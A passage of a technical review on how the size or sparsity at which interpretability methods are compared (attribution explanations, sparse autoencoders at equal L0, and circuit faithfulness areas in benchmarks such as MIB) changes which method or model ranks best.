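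Cutting every method's scores at the same threshold would be no fairer. A threshold of 0.5 keeps about half the words if the scores are random, but very few if a method scores most words near zero. Keeping the same number of words requires different thresholds for different methods.

Huang and Chan then ran the corrected tests on five datasets with two models, Llama and Mistral, and added a ninth method, ReAGent. They varied the target share from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points and computed the area under each curve. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency with both models. They averaged 0.427 with one model, against 0.459 to 0.505 for the other methods, and 0.365 with the other model, against 0.419 to 0.467. On IMDb, Value Zeroing rose from last place on the uncorrected test to first with one model and second with the other. In a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama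 model, random scores again came last on average, although they beat three gradient methods on IMDb.

The comprehensiveness results were less clear. On SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random scores had the largest area of the nine methods with one model and the second largest with the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average over the five datasets with both models, but with one model this depended on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Soft-NC can exceed 1, and with that model the areas ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ but stayed below 0.82 on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average would be 0.550, behind Value Zeroing at 0.568 and attention at 0.567. Huang and Chan also chose the number of model layers that worked best for Grad-ELLM on each dataset and model, but ran most of the other methods at default settings.

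Even when the same amount of input is kept, the ranking can change depending on whether the model's attention is held fixed. Attention controls how information moves between words in a language model, and it normally adjusts when words are removed. When Huang and Chan repeated the tests with attention fixed as it was for the full text, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh on comprehensiveness on one of the two models.

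The curves, unlike the areas, also show that attribution methods beat random scores only when the target share is above a half. On SST2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency when the test keeps between 50% and 65% of the words, and some do so on comprehensiveness from 60% up. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task or because the methods rank their top words in the wrong order.

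Despite this finding, they summarise the curves by area, and 10 of the 19 target shares are at or below 50%, so a method's lead over random scores in the summary comes largely from explanations that keep most of the text. Few users would want an explanation that long. The paper's illustrations highlight the top 10% of tokens, and at that size its sufficiency curves give little reason to prefer any method to random scores.

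The rankings may still be useful. Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on three of the datasets, in steps of 5% of the tokens, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Random ordering had the worst average insertion result for both models. The ordinary tests take the top-ranked words, while the soft tests draw words by chance, so a method can do well on one and poorly on the other at the same nominal size. A user who will see a fixed set of highlighted words should probably give more weight to the ordinary test at that size.

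### Feature budgets and map resolution

Explanations can also be compared by allowing each one the same number of features. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) does this for classifiers that can give one item several labels. Its method, FLEX, fits a simple linear model that imitates the classifier's decisions. White compares FLEX with decision trees and with Lasso, a linear method that drops weak features. He plots fidelity against the number of features per label, measuring fidelity as the ROC AUC of the imitating model's scores against the classifier's own decisions.

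With five features or fewer, the three methods perform similarly, though trees lead slightly on two of the five datasets. With about 20 or more, FLEX matches or beats the others on all but one dataset. On a music dataset, the trees reach 0.858 with about three features but fall to 0.764 with about 20, while FLEX reaches 0.969 with all of them. White concludes that the choice of budget doesn't matter because FLEX's curve rises. That seems wrong for a reader who can take in only three features, because a rising curve means short explanations have lower fidelity than long ones.

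White also tested the methods differently. He scored FLEX on the same predictions he fitted it to, as he acknowledges, but trained the trees and Lasso on one half of the data and scored them on the other. He attributes the trees' decline to overfitting, meaning that they learned accidental patterns in the training half. FLEX could overfit too, but scoring it on the predictions it was fitted to would hide this. So although the feature budgets are equal, FLEX's lead at large budgets is weak evidence that it is better.

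Another problem with using the area under these curves is that it depends on whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. White's email dataset has 1,001 features. The range from 20 features up, where FLEX does best, covers 98% of a linear axis but only 57% of the logarithmic axis he uses. Comparing methods at a fixed budget, such as five features, gives the same result on either axis.

The number of pixels kept may be a poor measure of the size of an image explanation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, partly by a sparseness score that is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. LIME, which scores whole patches of an image, got the highest scores, from 0.76 to 0.90. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a coarse map can look sparser only because of its low resolution,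 so they do not treat sparseness as a measure of quality. Grad-CAM, for example, often scores a 7 × 7 grid and enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. Keeping 2% of the pixels would leave roughly one solid patch from Grad-CAM, but could leave a thousand scattered pixels from a method that scores every pixel.

A sparse map can also be wrong. Grad-CAM's sparsest maps, with a sparsity score of 0.752, were for the EfficientViT-B2 classifier. Their highest-scoring point fell within a box around the object in 55% of images, compared with about 61% for a random point. It therefore makes more sense to compare maps at equal sparsity than to reward sparsity. With images, an evaluator could first average the finer maps over the coarse maps' grid, so that equal area also means similar detail.

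Testing at a single size is also risky, because that size may be uninformative. Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, a test that changed 224 features at a time for every method and checked whether the model's output changed in line with the attribution scores. The results were too noisy to distinguish the 11 methods in the analysis (p = 0.57). They note that this applies only to their settings and that other sizes might give different results. An evaluator could reduce this risk by choosing several sizes in advance, including the one that users will see, and reporting results for random scores alongside those for the real methods at each size.

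## Is it fair to compare sparse autoencoders at equal sparsity?

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at the same L0, because an SAE that can use more features at once can usually reconstruct the model's activations more accurately. Matching L0 removes that advantage, but it doesn't show whether the features are correct. If the chosen L0 is too low, an SAE with wrong features can reconstruct the activations better than one with the correct features.

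### How researchers train and score an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and gives every feature in the dictionary a strength, which is zero for most features. The decoder stores a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the basic design, training adjusts both parts to minimise

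‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes strengths towards zero, and a larger λ pushes harder. TopK needs no penalty, because it keeps a fixed number of features, k, for each input. BatchTopK keeps k per input on average, so some inputs can have more than others. In every design, L0 counts any feature with a strength above zero, however weak it is.

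The reconstruction error doesn't show whether the mistakes matter to the model. Researchers therefore also put x̂ back into the model in place of x and measure how well it predicts the next word. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, define

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

Each H is the model's prediction loss, where lower is better. H_orig is the loss with the original activation, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.9 and 10.5, the loss recovered is 7.6/8, or 0.95. The score looks high partly because setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much.

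### Why an error figure needs an L0

Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis as a baseline. It would beat every SAE if error were the only measure, because it can reconstruct activations perfectly, but to do so it needs about as many components as the activation has dimensions.

The comparison of L1 and TopK designs in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The toy model represents 22 features well. A feature counts as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The figures are averages over three training runs.

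| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction loss | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The L1 SAE in the first row has less than a third of the loss of the TopK SAE in the last row, but it uses nearly four times as many features. When both designs have an L0 of about 4, TopK has the lower loss and recovers all 22 features, while L1 recovers about 17. The L1 SAE has slightly more active features in this comparison, which favors L1.

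At an L0 of about 9, TopK's loss is about a seventh of the loss estimated from the neighbouring L1 rows, but TopK recovers no more of the true features. As L0 rises, both designs recover fewer features while their loss falls. Each of the toy model's 22 features is active in 5% of inputs, so an input has about 1.1 active features on average, which is below every L0 in the table.

Part of TopK's lead in loss comes from the L1 penalty making all feature strengths too small. Recalculating the strengths at an L0 of about 4, without changing which features were active, cut the error by 91% for L1 and 65% for TopK. If those percentages held for the averages in the table, L1 would have the lower loss (about 0.0013 against 0.0037) but still have the worse dictionary.

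Because a single L0 may be unrepresentative, researchers often train each design at several L0s and plot error or loss recovered against L0, which gives a sparsity-fidelity curve. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering L0s from 20 to 200. On their curves, BatchTopK does best below an L0 of 100, followed by TopK, and the basic design with an L1 penalty does worst. Between 100 and 500, most of the designs are about equal, so comparing them only at 300 would hide the clear differences at 50.

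### When the correct features lose

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this kind of comparison on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The activations had 50 features, all at right angles to one another, with about 11 active at a time. Some pairs of features tended to occur together and others tended not to. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. One trained at 18 learned many of them but mixed others together. In one trained at 5, every learned feature was a mixture of true features.

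They also built an SAE by hand from the true features and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. Anyone who compared the two at equal L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. The trained SAEs also had lower error at the other L0s below 11.

A two-feature example, adapted from their proof, shows why. Suppose feature A is active alone in 40% of inputs, A and B are active together in another 40%, and neither is active in the rest. Both have a strength of 1. On average 1.2 features are active, but the SAE can use only one at a time. If its first dictionary feature points exactly along A, the error is 0 when A is alone. When both are active, B is missing from the reconstruction and the error is 1. If that dictionary feature is instead tilted towards B, so that it points along A + εB, the error becomes ε²/(1 + ε²) when A is alone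 and (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²) when both are active.

| Tilt (ε) | Error, A alone | Error, A and B | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.802 | 0.325 |
| 0.67 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

A small tilt helps because the gain is proportional to ε, while the harm is proportional to ε squared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens with any number of features if some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use. Training then moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. They saw this in an experiment with five features, where two were active on average and the SAE had an L0 of 1.8.

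In the example with A and B, the SAE could do even better with one dictionary feature for "A alone" and another for "A and B together". It would then reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature, but it would have no separate feature for B. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary reconstructs everything at an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

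Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with the opposite sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The proof assumes only that features sometimes occur together, but in the five-feature experiment the mixing disappeared when features were active independently. This may be because the trained SAEs had constant terms and the SAE in the proof does not.

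Nobody has a hand-built SAE for a real language model, so researchers compare trained SAEs with each other. At a low L0, all of them probably contain mixtures, so the comparison might still identify the better training method. But it could also make a new method that came closer to the true features look worse than its rivals, and its inventors might abandon it.

This matters more if researchers commonly use L0s that are too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 by measuring how much the directions in a dictionary overlap, since mixing makes them overlap more. On the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0 of 11. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, they estimate that the right L0 is 200 to 250, but most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If they are right, nearly all of the usual range from 20 to 200 is too low for that layer. They acknowledge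 that the measure is better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one, and for another layer it hardly changed over a wide range of L0s.

### Equal error and different information

Two SAEs can also have the same L0 and error but make their errors in different places. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that this can change what a simple probe learns from the reconstructions. The probes in the proof use ridge regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activation's values and penalises large weights.

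His proof uses two inputs, each with an activation made of two numbers. In the version below, each reconstruction makes one number too large by 0.5. One input has the label 1 and the other has the label 0. The last two rows give the probe's prediction for the input labeled 1.

| | Original | Reconstruction 1 | Reconstruction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second input | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
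| Squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L0 | | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction, first input marked | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Prediction, second input marked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

If t is the nonzero number in the marked input's activation, the probe's weight w minimises ½(tw − 1)² + ½w². The prediction is then t²/(t² + 1), which is 0.50 when t is 1 and 0.69 when t is 1.5. Reconstruction 1 changes the prediction for the first label but not the second, and reconstruction 2 does the reverse. Neither is better overall, and we can't tell from error and L0 which one suits a given label.

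Neither reconstruction has lost any information, because dividing the 1.5 by 1.5 restores the original. The proposition concerns probes that penalise large weights. But two SAEs can also have equal error when both do lose information. Suppose activations record whether a statement is deceptive and whether it is in French, and the two properties are equally common and equally strong. An SAE that keeps only the first property has the same error and L0 as one that keeps only the second, but only the first SAE is useful to an auditor looking for deception.

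Deshpande also trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with an L0 of about 31. One SAE in each pair had an extra training term to preserve what probes can read. Its reconstruction error was within 0.4% of the other's, but the error in the probes' predictions was 10.6% to 11.4% lower. However, when he put the reconstructions back into the model and tested it on sentences like the one about Mary and John, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the SAEs that had the extra term. Which SAE in each pair is better therefore depends on whether the goal is to train probes or to reproduce the model's behaviour on that task.

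### How SAEBench treats sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient", because a small gain on it doesn't necessarily bring better features. They scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, with L0s from 20 to 1,000. One measure is loss recovered, and another asks a language model to describe features and predict when they will be active. The other six test what one can do with the features:

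- Sparse probing picks the few features most closely related to a concept, such as a text's language, and trains a probe on those alone.
- Absorption looks for gaps in a feature, such as a "starts with S" feature that is inactive for some words beginning with S.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on male professors and female nurses, deletes the features most related to gender, and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.
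- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse.
- RAVEL changes one fact and checks that others stay the same, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still expects Parisians to speak French.
- Unlearning tries to remove dangerous biology knowledge without harming other abilities.

SAEs often rank differently on these measures than on the curve of reconstruction against sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstruct activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at equal L0. Yet for L0s between 40 and 200, they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Above 200, they often lost this lead.

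The best L0 also differs between measures. Features are often easier to describe at a low L0. Sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be highest at moderate values, while RAVEL and TPP scores tend to be highest above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but they plot each measure against L0 separately and do not combine the eight measures into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary.

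### Checking the benchmark against known features

These measures are useful only if better SAEs score higher on them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested this using artificial activations with known features and 35 SAEs (five designs, each at seven L0s from 15 to 45). It compared the SAEs' benchmark scores with two measures of how well they recovered the known features. MCC measures how closely the dictionary's directions match the true ones, and F1 measures whether features are active at the right times. A rank correlation of 1 means that the benchmark ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC or F1 does, and −1 means the opposite order.

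| Benchmark | Features used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The number of deleted features is itself an operating point. Better SAEs tend to get higher SCR scores when 10 features are deleted but lower scores when 500 are. Even with 10 deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored one built from the true features. On Gemma-2-2b, SCR and TPP scores with 500 deleted features fell as training went on. The study advises against using either benchmark.

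Sparse probing did better, especially for concepts that combine two or three features. With 16 features, its scores for these concepts had correlations of 0.87 with MCC and 0.51 with F1. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable benchmark in the study, although it still had difficulty separating similar SAEs.

This weakens the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of the five measures they led on were SCR and TPP. Of the other three, the study didn't audit absorption, and it couldn't check RAVEL against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model. That leaves sparse probing, on which Karvonen and colleagues found only small differences between designs. Matryoshka SAEs may well have better features than their curve suggests, but their lead on five of eight measures is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

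The correlations are harder to interpret because they combine SAEs with different L0s. F1 tends to fall as L0 rises, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP tends to increase with L0. These trends alone could produce a negative correlation between TPP and F1, even if TPP ranked SAEs correctly at every L0. Testing whether a benchmark ranks designs correctly at equal sparsity would require a separate correlation at each L0, which would be very imprecise with only five SAEs per level.

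### What equal L0 leaves unequal

Matching L0 prevents an SAE from scoring better just because it has more features active. But the same L0 can suit one SAE better than another. In another test on the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 dictionary features. These gave the cleanest features at an L0 of about 7.6, compared with 11 for the larger dictionary, because they had fewer features to learn. Comparing the two sizes at an L0 of 8 would therefore favour the smaller dictionary.

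Designs also differ in how well they perform at a high L0. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. On Gemma-2-2b, its sparse-probing results were similar to BatchTopK's at low L0s and much better at high L0s.

Average L0 can also hide large differences between inputs. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) describes an SAE that uses more features for more complex text. In the paper's examples from one small model, it used between 103 and 394 features, while an ordinary TopK SAE set to 80 used 80 every time. Two SAEs with the same average L0 could therefore give a reader very different numbers of features to inspect on a particular prompt.

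Whether it is fair to compare SAEs at equal L0 depends on how the auditor will use the features. If she has to read every active feature, she should match L0, because it measures her workload. But at an L0 of 50, a 100-token prompt produces 5,000 feature activations, and she will probably look at only the few features most relevant to her question. In that case she should fix the number of features she will inspect, as sparse probing does, and let each SAE run at whatever L0 works best. On Gemma-2-2b, probes limited to 16 features did best with SAEs that had an L0 of around 200, so requiring an L0 of 50 would have excluded the best SAEs for this purpose.

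## Does the choice of circuit size change which method or model looks best?

The choice of circuit size can change which method or model looks best, and so can the way an average weights different sizes. One recent study compared the circuits of two models. The first model has a larger area under the faithfulness curve than the second when circuit size is on a logarithmic axis, but a smaller area when the axis is linear. It also reaches 70% faithfulness with a smaller circuit than the second model, but needs a larger one to reach 90%.

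### The faithfulness formula

When researchers test a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, they take the replacement values for everything outside it from a counterfactual sentence, one whose correct answer is "John". They then measure m, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

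where N is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component replaced. Suppose the whole model favours "Mary" by 3 points, the empty circuit favours "John" by 3, and the circuit favours "Mary" by 1.8. Its faithfulness is 4.8/6, or 0.8.

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it favours the right answer by the same margin as the model. Scores can exceed 1 because some components reduce the model's margin for the right answer. A circuit that omits them might favour "Mary" by 4.5 points, for a faithfulness of 1.25. A circuit made mostly of such components can score below 0.

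### How MIB averages over size

Most methods score every component and keep those above some threshold. Mueller and colleagues did not want the threshold to affect comparisons between methods, so their benchmark, MIB, averages over circuit size. It tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges (the connections between components), and computes two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

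where k is the share of edges kept. CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio (higher is better), and CMD for integrated circuit-model distance (zero is best).

MIB estimates both areas by joining the ten points with straight lines. This gives each circuit except the first and last a weight equal to half the distance between its neighbours. The 20% circuit, for example, lies between the 10% and 50% circuits, so its weight is half of 40%, or 20%. The last row of the table shows what the weights would be on a logarithmic axis.

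| Edges kept | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, linear axis | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.75% | 2% | 4% | 7.5% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Weight, logarithmic axis | 5.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Circuits with at most 1% of the edges account for 1.4% of the weight in the score on the linear axis, but would account for 38% on a logarithmic axis. Circuits with 20% or more of the edges account for 85% on the linear axis. This includes a quarter of the total weight for the 100% circuit, which is the whole model and therefore has a faithfulness of 1 for every method.

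MIB's formulas integrate over k itself, so the axis is linear. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) also describes both scores as linear. The published results fit this, because random circuits in GPT-2 have a CMD of 0.75 on the Mary-and-John task, the value a linear axis would give if random circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model. A logarithmic axis would give 0.95. The MIB paper illustrates the two areas on a logarithmic axis, where sizes up to 1% take up a third of the width, so a reader could easily think the scores are calculated that way too. The *Area under curve* function in auto_circuit, a software library for circuit research, lets the user choose either axis.

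A method's MIB score thus depends mostly on circuits that contain at least a fifth of the model's edges. In GPT-2 small, a fifth is about 6,500 edges, too many to trace by hand.

### Comparing nodes with edges

Some methods choose edges, and others choose whole nodes, such as attention heads (the components that move information between words). To put both on one scale, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a method includes only some of the numbers that a node outputs, each edge counts in proportion. The size of a circuit is

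|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over the edges (u, v) in C,

where N_u is the set of numbers that node u outputs and N_C is the set of numbers in the circuit. Suppose an attention head has 100 outgoing edges and outputs 768 numbers. A circuit that includes the whole head has to count 100 edges, one that uses only three of its connections counts 3, and one that includes 192 of the 768 numbers counts 25.

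Node circuits do poorly on this scale. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, the better of two node methods has a CMD of 0.27, while the edge version of the same method has 0.03. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because each node counts as so many edges. The edge count is a reasonable measure of how much of the model a circuit contains, but it may be a poor measure of the effort needed to study the circuit, since one head is unlikely to take 100 times as long to study as one connection.

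### Which methods do best on MIB

To measure an edge's importance exactly, researchers replace its value and rerun the model, which takes too long for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. EAP-IG improves the estimates by repeating the calculation at several steps between the original and counterfactual inputs. Mueller and colleagues found that one version, EAP-IG-inputs, had the best average on both CPR and CMD. Exact replacement did very well on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 (a CMD of 0.02) but badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5 (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, and that the effects of replacing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

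The ranking is different on the model trained to contain a known circuit. EAP-IG-inputs had an ROC AUC over edges of 0.71, while three versions of plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, and another version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. The method with the best average faithfulness was therefore not the best at recovering a known circuit, although this is only one artificial model.

CPR and CMD can also rank methods differently. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. For multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the node method NAP-IG had the highest CPR, 1.87, compared with 1.00 for plain EAP. But in MIB's own results, NAP-IG's CMD was 0.33, much worse than EAP's 0.09.

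MIB's CPR and CMD scores come from different circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which describes one of the entries, reports that MIB ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute value of their scores for CMD. The CPR circuits therefore leave out edges that harm performance, while the CMD circuits include the most harmful ones early. This explains how EAP-IG-inputs can have a CPR (average faithfulness) of 3.20 and a CMD (average distance of faithfulness from 1) of 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2. If both scores came from the same circuits, a CPR of 3.20 would imply a CMD of at least 2.20.

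*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to this use of unsigned scores. A method that is good at finding harmful edges will include them in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens its CMD. A complete account of the model must include those edges, but a small circuit that includes them before the helpful edges they counteract will behave much worse than the model.

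### When small circuits count for more

Vaidyanathan and colleagues wanted a score that favours methods whose small circuits already work. Their circuit recognition score (CRS) averages faithfulness across circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, counting any value above 1 as 1. They illustrate it with two faithfulness curves for a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B. One is high from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at zero until the circuit has about 1% of the components and then rises above 1.

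| Score (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

MIB's scores give small circuits so little weight that the late curve loses almost nothing by failing at those sizes. The early curve is clearly better for someone who wants to read the circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared their method, JuntaLearner, with a rival, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits did the task better than the model itself. CMD penalizes this, and MAttr averaged about 0.92 on it, compared with about 0.24 for JuntaLearner. (Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75 in MIB's own results.) MAttr also had the higher CRS for faithfulness, because its curve rises earlier. Since their new score ranked the rival above JuntaLearner, it is less likely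 that they designed the score to favor their own method.

### A standard and a robust model

The same choices affect comparisons between models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, asked whether adversarial training makes a model's circuits smaller. During this training, an attack repeatedly alters the numbers that represent each word to worsen the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well anyway. Elimadi started from GPT-2 small and trained one standard copy and six adversarial ones on the same billion tokens in the same order. The paper mainly compares the standard copy with the adversarial copy that best resisted attack, called the robust model. Both still got more than 99% of Mary-and-John sentences right.

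The robust model is simpler by some measures. With SAEs of the same dictionary size and an L0 of 32, its reconstruction error was 2.7% lower, and 26% fewer features were active at the relevant words. To see whether its circuit was also smaller, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges in each model with EAP-IG and measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes on 200 prompts.

| Edges kept | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
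|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model needs 512 edges to reach 70% faithfulness, and the robust model needs 1,000. Both need 1,000 edges at 80% and 85%. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges, while the robust model still needs 1,000. At 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 edges and the robust model needs 2,000.

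Elimadi computed the area under the curve on a logarithmic axis, where the maximum is about 10.4, and got 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. Both areas are low because circuits with fewer than about 100 edges have negative faithfulness, which Elimadi thinks is probably due to ranking edges by unsigned scores. The standard model's area is about 0.41 larger than the robust model's for circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges and about 0.14 smaller for larger ones. On a linear axis like MIB's, the same faithfulness figures give the robust model the larger area, 0.964 against 0.944, so which model looks better depends on the axis.

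Elimadi distinguishes the area from the circuit size needed for a given faithfulness. The area measures how much of the behaviour partial circuits recover, including circuits that are less than 85% faithful. Elimadi argues that anything less faithful than that doesn't reproduce the behaviour well enough to be a circuit, and so bases the paper's claim about circuit size only on targets of 85% and above. The 85% limit is a judgement, but the general point seems right. A fragment that recovers a third of the model's preference for "Mary" doesn't explain how the model does the task, and we learn little about which model would be easier to understand by comparing two such fragments.

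### How firm the size difference is

The 16 circuit sizes are far apart, so each count is only an upper limit on the number of edges needed. At 90%, the standard model needs between 2,000 and 4,000 edges and the robust model needs between 512 and 1,000, so the true ratio between them could be from about 2 to about 8. At 95%, it could be from 4 to 16.

The standard model's curve is also nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, where faithfulness rises only from 0.87 to 0.91, so a small change in the faithfulness target greatly changes the circuit size needed. With 1,000 edges each, the two models differ by only 0.04 in faithfulness, but the sizes needed to reach 90% faithfulness differ by a factor of four. At 2,000 edges, the standard model is 0.01 below that target. Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model, on one set of prompts, and did not estimate the uncertainty, so this shortfall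 could be due to chance.

The 95% result also depends on counting the first size that reaches the target. The robust model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 at 4,000. If the circuit had to stay above 95% at every larger size, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000. The difference would then shrink from eightfold to twofold.

At high faithfulness, it is more certain that adversarial models need fewer edges than how many fewer they need. All six needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95% faithfulness. When Elimadi trained another pair on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The reversal at 70% did not recur in this pair, where the robust model needed 512 edges and the standard model 1,000.

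All these models are derived from GPT-2 small, and they were equally good at only one task. On a second task, which requires the model to name a later year than the one in the prompt, both models reached 90% with 256 edges. The robust model needed fewer edges to reach 95%, but it was worse at the task, so Elimadi doesn't count this as a fair test.

### Circuits with the same task loss

Researchers can also set a limit on task loss and compare how many parts each model's circuit needs to meet it. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 with weight-sparse models, in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero to make the circuits small enough for a person to follow.

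However, a circuit can meet a loss limit without being faithful to the model. The loss depends only on the probability the circuit gives the correct answer, not on how closely it matches the whole model. Suppose the whole model gives the correct answer, "Mary", a probability of 70%, and a pruned circuit gives it 90%. Their losses are 0.36 and 0.11, so with a limit of 0.15 the circuit passes and the model it is supposed to explain fails. Pruning for low loss can produce such circuits because removing components that interfere with the right answer lowers the loss. The CPR scores above 1 on MIB show that circuits in real models often outperform the whole model. A circuit that leaves out the causes of a model's mistakes would mislead an auditor who wants to know when the model will go wrong.

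Comparing circuits at a fixed loss can still give consistent results about size. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained ordinary and weight-sparse models to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They extracted several kinds of circuit, including one under a loss limit, and ranked training conditions by circuit size. For the circuits under a loss limit, the ranking was the same whether they treated two parts of each attention head as one component or two, across the loss limits they tried.

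It was harder to say which components belonged in the circuits. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten attention heads in an ordinary model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Two circuits of the same size can therefore come from the same ranking but contain different heads. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to chance.

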